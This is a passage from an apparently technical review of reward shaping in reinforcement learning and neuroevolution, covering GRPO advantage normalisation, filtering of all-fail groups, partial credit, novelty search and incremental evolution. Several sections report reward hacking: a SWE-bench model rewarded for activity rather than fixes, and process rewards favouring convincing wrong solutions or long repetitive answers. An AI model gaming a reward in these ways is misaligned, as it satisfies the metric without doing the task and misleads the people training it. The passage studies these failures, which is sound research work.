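Wang's software pooled the rewards from all the steps of the four attempts, up to 200 numbers, and divided them by their spread, whereas the table above compares four totals. The weight cancels in the same way, but a tiny total gave no protection because the reward can go up and down at every step even if the changes add up to almost nothing.

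Prediction reward weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 led to final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%, with advantages of about the same size. This test alone does not prove that the prediction reward caused the collapse, because the runs also penalized invalid actions by 0.1 points, which could have produced much of the spread in rewards at the lowest weight. But models trained with the same penalty and no prediction reward did not collapse, and the collapsed models made perfect predictions, which also suggests that the prediction reward was responsible.

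### What prevented the collapse

Wang tried several changes on the 4-billion-parameter model. The success rates are averages over the last six checks during training:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, faded out slowly | 0.0% |
| Prediction reward, faded out before the decline | 40.1% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
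| Prediction reward, no division by the spread | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division by the spread | 52.6% |

The slow fade had lowered the weight only to about 0.068 when performance began to decline, and the cancellation made that reduction useless. Dropping all-fail groups worked better, but it discarded 23% to 77% of the training samples at each step. Larger groups did not help, as models trained with 8 or 16 attempts per group also collapsed.

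Removing the division was the most effective change, but only when Wang made it from the start of the run. When Wang removed it from a run that had already collapsed, the success rate stayed at zero for another 50 steps. By then no attempt succeeded and almost every prediction was correct, so there were almost no differences in reward for the model to learn from.

Other algorithms showed the same pattern. With the prediction reward, training collapsed under GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps the division by the spread within a group, but not under PPO or RLOO, which don't use that division.

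Wang also replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied by a similar amount. The success rate fell to 23.4%. Magnified noise can therefore damage training, but the collapse to zero occurred with a reward the model could learn to control.

Most of these results come from one run each, and chance can shift the averages by several percentage points. That is small compared with a fall from 49.5% to 1%, but it makes the successful remedies hard to rank. None of the remedies made the prediction reward useful. Removing the division let the model do about as well with the reward as without it.

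The problem can also occur without all-fail groups. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the task reward was a score between 0 and 1, so attempts rarely tied at zero. The prediction reward still reduced the success rate on the smaller version of the shop from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4%. The task scores in a group can be so similar that even a small shaping reward outweighs the differences between them.

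### The same cancellation in evolution

Fitness-proportionate selection, which the Wankelmut experiment used, also cancels the weight. While no candidate has reached a milestone and all the partial-credit scores are positive, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is

λsᵢ / (λs₁ + λs₂ + … + λs_N) = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

Four candidates with shaping scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have chances of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of being selected, whether the shaping reward's weight λ is 1 or 0.01. The smaller weight therefore does not limit the shaping reward's influence until a candidate reaches a milestone. If the first candidate then earns one point for a milestone, its chance rises to 40% with λ = 1 and to 98% with λ = 0.01.

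This applies to the early generations of the Wankelmut combinations, as long as their scores were positive. Until a candidate had switched in both worlds, multiplying the cumulative reward by 0.01 did not weaken selection for that reward.

Evolution can escape the influence of partial credit more easily than GRPO because all candidates compete with each other. The first candidate to reach a milestone immediately reduces that influence across the whole population. GRPO compares attempts only with others at the same task, so a success on one task doesn't change the advantages in a group where every attempt at another task failed.

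Adding a constant to every score weakens fitness-proportionate selection, as shown earlier, but doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group average. When all candidates have reached the same milestones, the size of any positive weight on the per-step reward makes no difference to evolutionary methods that use only the order of the scores.

### Choosing which groups to ignore

Some training programs discard groups whose attempts are all equally good and replace them with new ones. This only removes all-fail groups if the program compares the right numbers. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, tested the choice on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The reward was

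1 for a correct answer − 0.3 × (length in characters / 512, up to a maximum of 1)

The length penalty is not partial credit for progress, but it has the same effect on an all-fail group: it ranks the wrong answers, with the shortest first. The model started at about 71.5% accuracy. After 40 training steps, the averages over four runs were:

| Groups that training ignored | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0% |
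| Groups whose total rewards were all the same | 4.0% |
| Groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong | 75.4% |

A filter based on total reward keeps most groups in which every answer is wrong, because wrong answers of different lengths get different rewards. Both with this filter and with no filter, the model's responses shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens, too short to work out an answer. Lowering the weight of the length penalty to 0.1 did not prevent this.

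Yu gives an example of how the division magnifies the penalty. If the rewards in an all-fail group range from −0.30 to −0.05, their standard deviation is about 0.09, and the largest advantages are about 1.4. Without the division, they would be about 0.12, compared with about 0.7 in a group with both correct and wrong answers. Removing the division prevented the collapse in Yu's tests too, including on harder problems with a 7-billion-parameter model.

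The harm also depends on which behaviour the extra reward favours. When Yu gave extra reward to wrong answers that were longer or in the expected format, accuracy stayed above 73%, though each version was run only once, for 40 steps. A plausible explanation is that a model can still solve the problem while writing more or using the right format, but not if it stops after a few tokens.

### Credit for exact progress

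Filtering out all-fail groups makes training safer, but the model then learns nothing from tasks it always fails. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) kept these groups and ranked the failures by how much of the task each had completed. They built 1,170 long computer tasks, such as turning six months of messy retail data into a clean database. For each task, a program created the correct data and then corrupted a copy for the model to repair. The correct version remained hidden, and another program could check every stage of the repair against it.

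The progress score Φ is a weighted sum of the scores for the separate stages, with a maximum of 1. The score for a stage cannot exceed the lowest score among the stages it depends on. A correct summary therefore earns nothing if the table beneath it is wrong, and the total falls if the model damages completed work. The total reward for an attempt was

(1 if the submitted work passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × final Φ

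This is the choice mentioned earlier of keeping the final potential, so that failures can earn different rewards.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the progress scores could distinguish between failed attempts. They took 12 versions of the retail task and had an untrained model and a trained model each attempt every version eight times. All 192 attempts failed, so a reward for success alone would have given no signal in any of the 24 groups of eight, but the progress scores differed within every group. Some attempts had only a few correct pieces and scored 0.05, while others completed most stages and scored 0.69 or 0.90. One built the complete database and scored 1, but failed because it ran out of room before submitting it.

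Hu and colleagues cite Wang's result and agree that λ cancels when no attempt passes, but they argue that this is safe in their case because Φ measures exact progress. There may be another reason. The paper's general formula subtracts the group average and divides by the spread, but the description of the training recipe includes only the subtraction. If training left out the division, the weight of 0.25 limited the influence of partial credit. The experiment therefore does not show whether exact progress alone would have prevented a collapse under standard GRPO.

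They also compared rewards by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and testing it on 18 computing and mathematics tasks:

| Reward | Average score | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Success only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Success + Φ at every turn | 0.29 | 1 of 18 |
| Success + change in Φ at every turn | 0.29 | 2 of 18 |

Progress rewards raised the average score, but even the best one led to only one more solved task. The reduction in computation was clearer. A training step took 16.7 GPU-hours with the success reward and 9.0 with changes in Φ, probably because the program had to replace fewer groups whose rewards were all identical.

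Rewarding Φ itself at every turn lets a model collect credit repeatedly for the same finished work, as the cumulative reward does in the Wankelmut task. Hu and colleagues found that this made attempts longer and caused more of them to run out of room before submitting.

Even when progress is measured exactly, partial credit can give a higher average score to the model that passes less often. Suppose partial credit has a weight of 0.25. A model that passes 10% of the time and whose failures have an average Φ of 0.9 earns about 0.33 points per attempt, while one that passes 20% of the time and whose failures average 0.1 earns 0.27. Hu and colleagues calculate that, at this weight, such a reversal is possible only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. Reversals can therefore still happen on hard tasks, where most success rates are low.

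### When exact partial credit makes little difference

The benefit of exact partial credit can also depend on the model. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed two to eight paragraphs from long documents and trained models to put them back in order. A perfect order earned one point. Any other answer that used each paragraph exactly once earned the fraction of paragraphs in the right place under partial credit, and nothing under the sparse reward.

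Partial credit should matter most with eight paragraphs. A random order has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being perfect, but it places one paragraph correctly on average, which earns 0.125 points under partial credit. With two paragraphs, the partial-credit and sparse rewards are identical, since a wrong order places neither paragraph correctly. Training started with the two-paragraph tasks, so a model could earn the sparse reward early and build up to the harder tasks.

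The two rewards gave similar results on RULER, a test of long-text understanding, for an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but the sparse reward did much worse for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Xiao and colleagues suspect that sparse rewards made the Qwen model's training unstable. The Qwen model had the higher RULER score before training, 68.9 compared with 58.8, so lower initial ability does not explain the result.

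### Credit for activity

Partial credit can also give failed attempts different scores without measuring progress. The book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes six attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in software projects. The first run rewarded only fixes that passed the tests. Almost every group failed, and within about 30 steps the model's outputs shrank to around four tokens.

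Later runs added rewards for output length, running commands and producing code changes. These rewards gave failed attempts different scores, which helped keep training stable. The final run lasted 146 steps without collapsing, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs. Verma concludes that the partial credit rewarded the model for activity rather than for fixing bugs.

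The rewards did favour activity, but the evidence that the model learned to exploit them is weaker. Verma writes that the model produced more edits, test runs and code changes. If it had been getting better at collecting activity points, its average reward should have risen, but it fell slightly, from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end. Verma also lists other possible causes of the failure, including a task too hard for the model and a training set of only about 280 bugs. Several settings changed along with the rewards, so the runs cannot isolate the effect of partial credit.

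### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

In mathematics, partial credit commonly comes from a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step of a solution. It can give high scores to wrong solutions that read well. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to subtract the average score of the wrong attempts from each wrong attempt's score. Wrong attempts with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 then receive +0.1, 0 and −0.1, so as a group they no longer gain from sounding convincing. But when every attempt in a group is wrong, the model being trained has only these differences to learn from, and the most convincing wrong solution still gets the highest reward.

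The way a training program combines the step scores matters too. Reinforcement learning usually adds them up, as the cumulative reward does. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared this with using only the lowest score, on the grounds that one wrong step can ruin a solution:

sum: return from step t = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

minimum: return from step t = the lowest of rₜ, rₜ₊₁, …, rₙ

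The second formula applies up to the worst step in the whole solution. Steps after that have a return of zero.

One of their training examples had nine steps and a wrong answer. The first three steps, which planned the solution, scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The next six, which carried it out, scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. If a step's return is the sum of its score and all later scores, the first step's return is 2.54, so training makes the planning more likely even though the solution fails. Most of the later steps have negative returns and become less likely, so the model can learn to plan without solving the problem.

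With the minimum, the first seven steps all had a return of −0.70. Cheng and colleagues used a softer version that gives low scores more weight without ignoring the others. With this version, all nine returns were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest, −0.32.

When a model's reward is the sum of its step scores, the model can keep raising its reward by adding steps. Twenty planning steps that each score 0.9 add up to 18, while their minimum is still 0.9. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. Training with the minimum performed about as well as training on correct final answers and needed only about 30% as many training steps.

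Using the minimum step score still leaves a shortcut. It can favour very short solutions, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues observed responses with only one step, or none, and had to adjust how they compared attempts. Their best model combined the step scores with a small share of rewards for correct final answers. Those rewards could also be wrong, and when the checker accepted long, repetitive responses as correct, learning collapsed within five training steps.

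Scoring each attempt by its lowest per-step reward would not have fixed the Wankelmut task. In the 20-cell example with thresholds of ±0.9, the waiting robot's lowest reward is 0.22. The robot that shuttles between the thresholds receives −0.84 after each turn, so it would still rank below the waiting robot. The minimum suits tasks where a good attempt never needs a low-scoring step, but the shuttling robot has to pass through low-scoring positions.

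*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids repeated credit in another way, by rewarding a reasoning step only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above its previous high. If the confidence score goes from 1 to 3, drops to 2, returns to 3 and then reaches 4, the rewards are 2, 0, 0 and 1. Under the same rule, the waiting robot would collect 0.84 points on its way up and nothing while it waited, and a robot that reached the threshold would collect 0.91. The rule would no longer favour waiting, but it would not reward any switches after the first.

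## What can help when changing the reward is not enough?

None of the four reward schemes in the Wankelmut study produced the intended behaviour. Three of them rewarded switches so heavily that no other behaviour could score noticeably higher than the correct one, so a better reward for the same behaviour would have helped little. Engineers can instead change how the search explores, which tasks it trains on, or how it alters the networks.

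### Did the networks need modules?

*Sooner than Expected* explains the failure as a chicken-and-egg problem. The robot needs a routine for climbing, a routine for descending and a switch that chooses between them. The routines and the switch are useless without each other, so selection doesn't favor any one part until the others exist. Schmickl and colleagues also speculate that learning to descend "destroys" the structure that a network uses for climbing. In their view, evolution needs a way to form modules (separate parts of a network that each do one job), freeze the useful ones and combine them. Reinforcement learning has a related weakness, the loss of old skills during training on new ones. This is usually called catastrophic forgetting, the term used in *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025).

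The parts depend on each other less than the chicken-and-egg argument requires. A robot that can only climb earns a point in both worlds, and a switch is useful without a climbing or descending routine. For example, a robot could always start by moving right and reverse whenever a sensor reading becomes extreme, without ever comparing its two sensors. In a 20-cell row with thresholds of ±0.95, it would make 18 switches in one world and 17 in the other, compared with 18 in each for a correct controller. One of the two networks that Schmickl and colleagues built by hand had no descending routine, only a climbing routine and a switch that reversed its output.

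Damage to earlier learning is more plausible, because the simple network's 30% mutation rate changed about 12 of its 41 weights in each child. If the robot's first turn depends on ten particular weights, a child has only about a 2.8% chance (0.7^10) of inheriting all ten unchanged. Many changes do no harm, and the best candidate always survived unaltered. Still, a lower mutation rate might have protected the first turn without modules, but Schmickl and colleagues report only one rate for each type of network.

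Reviewers of the 2021 version were not convinced either. One asked Schmickl and colleagues to replace the guess about destroyed structure with a scientific conclusion. Another found too little evidence that the task needs modules, and noted that they could have tested the idea with methods from their own discussion, such as alternating between tasks over the generations and penalising every connection. Schmickl and colleagues had excluded methods that favour modules because their benchmark tests whether modules can emerge unaided. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it left their explanation untested. Schmickl and colleagues nevertheless conclude in the 2021 abstract that other evolutionary methods will fail too, unless those methods favour modules and protect what has already evolved.

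The reviewer who doubted the need for modules also questioned whether the search was uninformed, since the evolved networks followed the layout of the hand-built ones. The objection is fair, but it also makes the failure more striking, because the search started with a layout that the researchers knew could solve the task.

Switching between strategies may be hard to evolve for reasons that have little to do with modules. According to the book chapter *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a small change in the environment can require a drastically different action, and some tasks require a controller to blend strategies instead of switching cleanly between them. The Wankelmut robot has to switch abruptly because one step across a threshold reverses the correct direction.

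### Starting from a network that already works

In a separate experiment, Schmickl and colleagues started evolution from a hand-built network. This network already used its sensors to go back and forth, but it turned late in one of the two worlds. Evolution removed the delay, which made the behaviour optimal.

Random changes can therefore perfect a controller that is already close to the best behaviour. But the hand-built network already had a working switch, which evolution never found from random weights. The experiment does not show how close to the best behaviour a search has to start. Researchers could measure this by scrambling more and more of the hand-built weights until evolution no longer recovers the behaviour.

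The result also counts somewhat against the need for modules. Evolution improved the network's behaviour by giving values to additional links between its neurons, which made its parts less separate. Schmickl and colleagues describe the network as "flattened". Modules may make the behaviour easier to find, but this network did not need to keep them clearly separate to perform it.

### Rewarding new behaviour

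*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates deception with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push both fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. A search that keeps only improvements would never take that step.

An experiment with pictures is an extreme case. On the website Picbreeder, people evolve images by choosing the ones they like, and users arrived at a picture of a skull after 74 generations without aiming for one. Woolley and Stanley (2013) report in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* that when they made this picture the goal of an automatic search with the same algorithm, twenty runs of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it. The images that lead to a skull do not look much like one, so a search that rewards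 resemblance discards them.

Lehman and Stanley's remedy, novelty search, ignores the reward and selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. The designer first decides how to describe a behaviour, for example by the place where a robot stops. The algorithm keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they appeared. It then scores each candidate x by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

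novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

Suppose earlier lamp robots stopped 4, 6 and 9 metres along the line to the lamp, and k is 2. A new robot that stops at 8 metres is 1 and 2 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is the average, 1.5. A robot that drives 5 metres the wrong way is 9 and 11 metres from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 10. A reward for getting closer would favour the robot at 8 metres, while novelty search favours the one that drove the wrong way. If a wall blocks the direct route, a robot may need to drive away from the lamp to get round it. The program still checks whether each robot has reached the lamp, but only so that it can stop the search when one does.

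Lehman and Stanley tested the method in two simulated mazes with dead ends close to the goal. The robot had six sensors for walls and four for the direction of the goal. Its controllers evolved with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. The researchers chose parents by their final distance from the goal, by the novelty of their final position, or at random. Each method had 40 runs of up to 250,000 candidates per maze:

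| Parents chosen by | Medium maze solved | Candidates needed on average | Hard maze solved | Candidates needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

(A later passage in the paper gives four successes for the distance reward in the hard maze instead of three.) Novelty search also found simpler solutions in the medium maze, averaging about 25 connections, against 67 for the distance reward. In a separate test with a two-legged robot, its controllers walked further than those evolved to walk far.

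The runs with random parents give a rough idea of how a milestone-only reward would have done, because such a reward also leaves the choice of parents to chance until a robot reaches the goal, and the first success ends the run. Compared with choosing parents at random, grading robots by distance raised the number of successful runs in the medium maze from 21 to 40. In the hard maze, where a robot first has to explore places that score much worse, grading by distance was no better than choosing them at random.

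Novelty search can fail when there are too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so a robot could count as novel just by wandering off in a slightly different direction. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search with the distance reward solved it in 2.

The method also depends on a sensible description of behaviour. Recording 200 positions along the robot's path instead of only the last one made no significant difference. Even a crude grid that distinguished only 16 final positions worked, although the search then needed about 117,000 candidates on average. But when Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the success rate in the hard maze fell to 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different corridors counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal. Comparing every candidate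 with the archive also takes extra computation, but all 40 runs with an archive limited to 250 entries succeeded.

In the Wankelmut task, novelty search would remove the incentive to wait at the threshold, because waiting is new only once, but it would not necessarily produce a robot that uses its sensors. If novelty were measured by final position, a 20-cell row would allow only 20 outcomes, and the robot would learn little about switching by reaching each of them. If it were measured by the whole path, the search could keep finding new zigzags that ignore the sensors. Measuring how the path changes when the world is mirrored would favour controllers that respond to their sensors, but a designer would have to know that this change matters.

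A search can also keep the original reward and treat novelty as a second goal. In multi-objective selection, the algorithm prefers a candidate unless another is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Suppose three candidates have rewards of 9, 4 and 3 and novelty scores of 1, 10 and 5. The algorithm prefers the first two and drops the third, which is worse than the second on both scores. With a milestone reward, all candidates tie on reward until one succeeds, so novelty alone guides the search until then.

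In *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* (2012), Mouret and Doncieux compared several ways of encouraging varied behaviour across three tasks and two controller encodings. Encouraging variety substantially improved evolution in every experiment, and multi-objective methods were the most efficient. A general-purpose measure, which counts the places where two records of behaviour differ, did at least as well as measures designed for each task, so a designer may not always need to work out which differences matter.

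Woolley and Stanley warn that bringing a deceptive reward back into the search can bring back the deception. This warning applies more to a reward for distance than to a milestone reward, which cannot mislead the search while every candidate scores zero. They instead let a person pick promising behaviours on a screen and ran short bursts of novelty search from them. In Lehman and Stanley's mazes, this outperformed novelty search alone by a factor of three to four and was eight to ten times faster in real time, even with a person involved. Human attention limits the method, since people typically keep up this kind of selection for only 10 to 20 generations per session.

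### Starting with an easier task

Incremental evolution starts with a version of the task that early candidates can solve, then makes it harder. Lehman and Stanley cite the 1997 work by Gomez and Miikkulainen as an example. The milestone reward can stay the same because the milestone is easier to reach in the easier task.

Moving the goal away in stages can greatly reduce the number of candidates needed. When the lamp robot has to make six correct turns, each with a one-in-ten chance, blind sampling needs about three million controllers for a 95% chance of at least one success. Suppose instead that the lamp starts one turn away and moves one turn further each time a robot reaches it. If children keep the turns their parents learned, each candidate has a one-in-ten chance of completing the current stage, and fewer than 300 candidates give a 95% chance of completing all six.

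This plan still works with some forgetting. If a child keeps each earlier turn with 70% probability, the search needs about 800 candidates. But if that probability is only 10%, a candidate in the last stage has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the same as a random controller on the full task.

The designer also has to find suitable stages. Lehman and Stanley call incremental evolution difficult and ad hoc, because the designer needs detailed knowledge of the steps that lead to the goal and must decide when to move to the next stage. A badly chosen stage can also teach the wrong habit. A robot that first trains with the lamp in plain view may learn to drive straight at it, and that habit will trap it once a wall blocks the way.

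The Wankelmut switch reward already loosely divides the task into stages, since a robot earns one point for its first switch and another for its second. The best simple network still stopped after its first turn, so an easier start might not have been enough. A more promising sequence would start with a single row, where any back-and-forth movement scores well, and then gradually vary the row's length.

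### Protecting what has already evolved

A search can reduce forgetting by freezing the older parts of a network. Inden and Jost tested this in *Evolving neural networks to follow trajectories of arbitrary complexity* (2019) with a simulated agent that had to follow a winding path across an endless plane. The path could change direction every 30 time steps. At each step, the agent earned one point minus its distance from where it should have been, and the episode ended if the agent was more than one unit from that position. Once agents could follow most of the path, the program added new segments to the end.

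This reward came at every step, but it did not favour waiting. The correct position moved 0.1 units per step, so an agent that stopped on a straight stretch would be too far away after about ten steps.

Inden and Jost argue that evolution normally slows down as networks grow. If every weight has a fixed chance of changing, a larger network has more changes per child, and eventually harmful changes build up faster than selection can remove them. If the number of changes per child is fixed instead, useful changes to any given weight become rarer as the network grows. Their method therefore changes only the most recently added parts and freezes the rest.

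Inden and Jost combined freezing with three other features, two of which help new parts take effect. One is a mutation that adds a neuron with a link to an output but no inputs. The neuron does nothing at first, so it cannot disrupt the network, but evolution can build a new module around it. The other is the use of sin(πx) as the output function. Networks of this kind often use tanh, which barely changes once its input is large. If the existing neurons contribute a total of 3, the output is 0.995, and a new neuron that contributes −1 lowers it only to 0.964. With sin(πx), a new contribution between −1 and +1 can move the output to any value in its range.

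With all four features, the complexity of the evolved behaviour grew roughly linearly over thousands of generations, reaching up to a hundred times what standard methods achieved. However, freezing alone was not enough, and it was not the largest contributor. The method also leaves some networks with neurons that never become useful, a drawback that Inden and Jost consider reasonable.

In the 2021 version of the Wankelmut paper, Schmickl and colleagues argue that protecting evolved functions would require prior knowledge of the solution. Inden and Jost's experiment challenges this claim, because their rule freezes parts of the network by age and needs no such knowledge. But their task helps by fixing the order of learning, since an agent that strays from an early segment never reaches the later ones. In the Wankelmut task, the oldest part of a network might produce a blind zigzag, and freezing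 it would preserve the wrong behaviour.

Inden and Jost's agents also had no sensors to tell them where the path went. They succeeded by memorising a route, the kind of solution Schmickl and colleagues wanted to rule out. It is unknown whether the same protection would help a robot learn to turn in response to its sensors, and no one appears to have published a later attempt at the Wankelmut task that could answer this.
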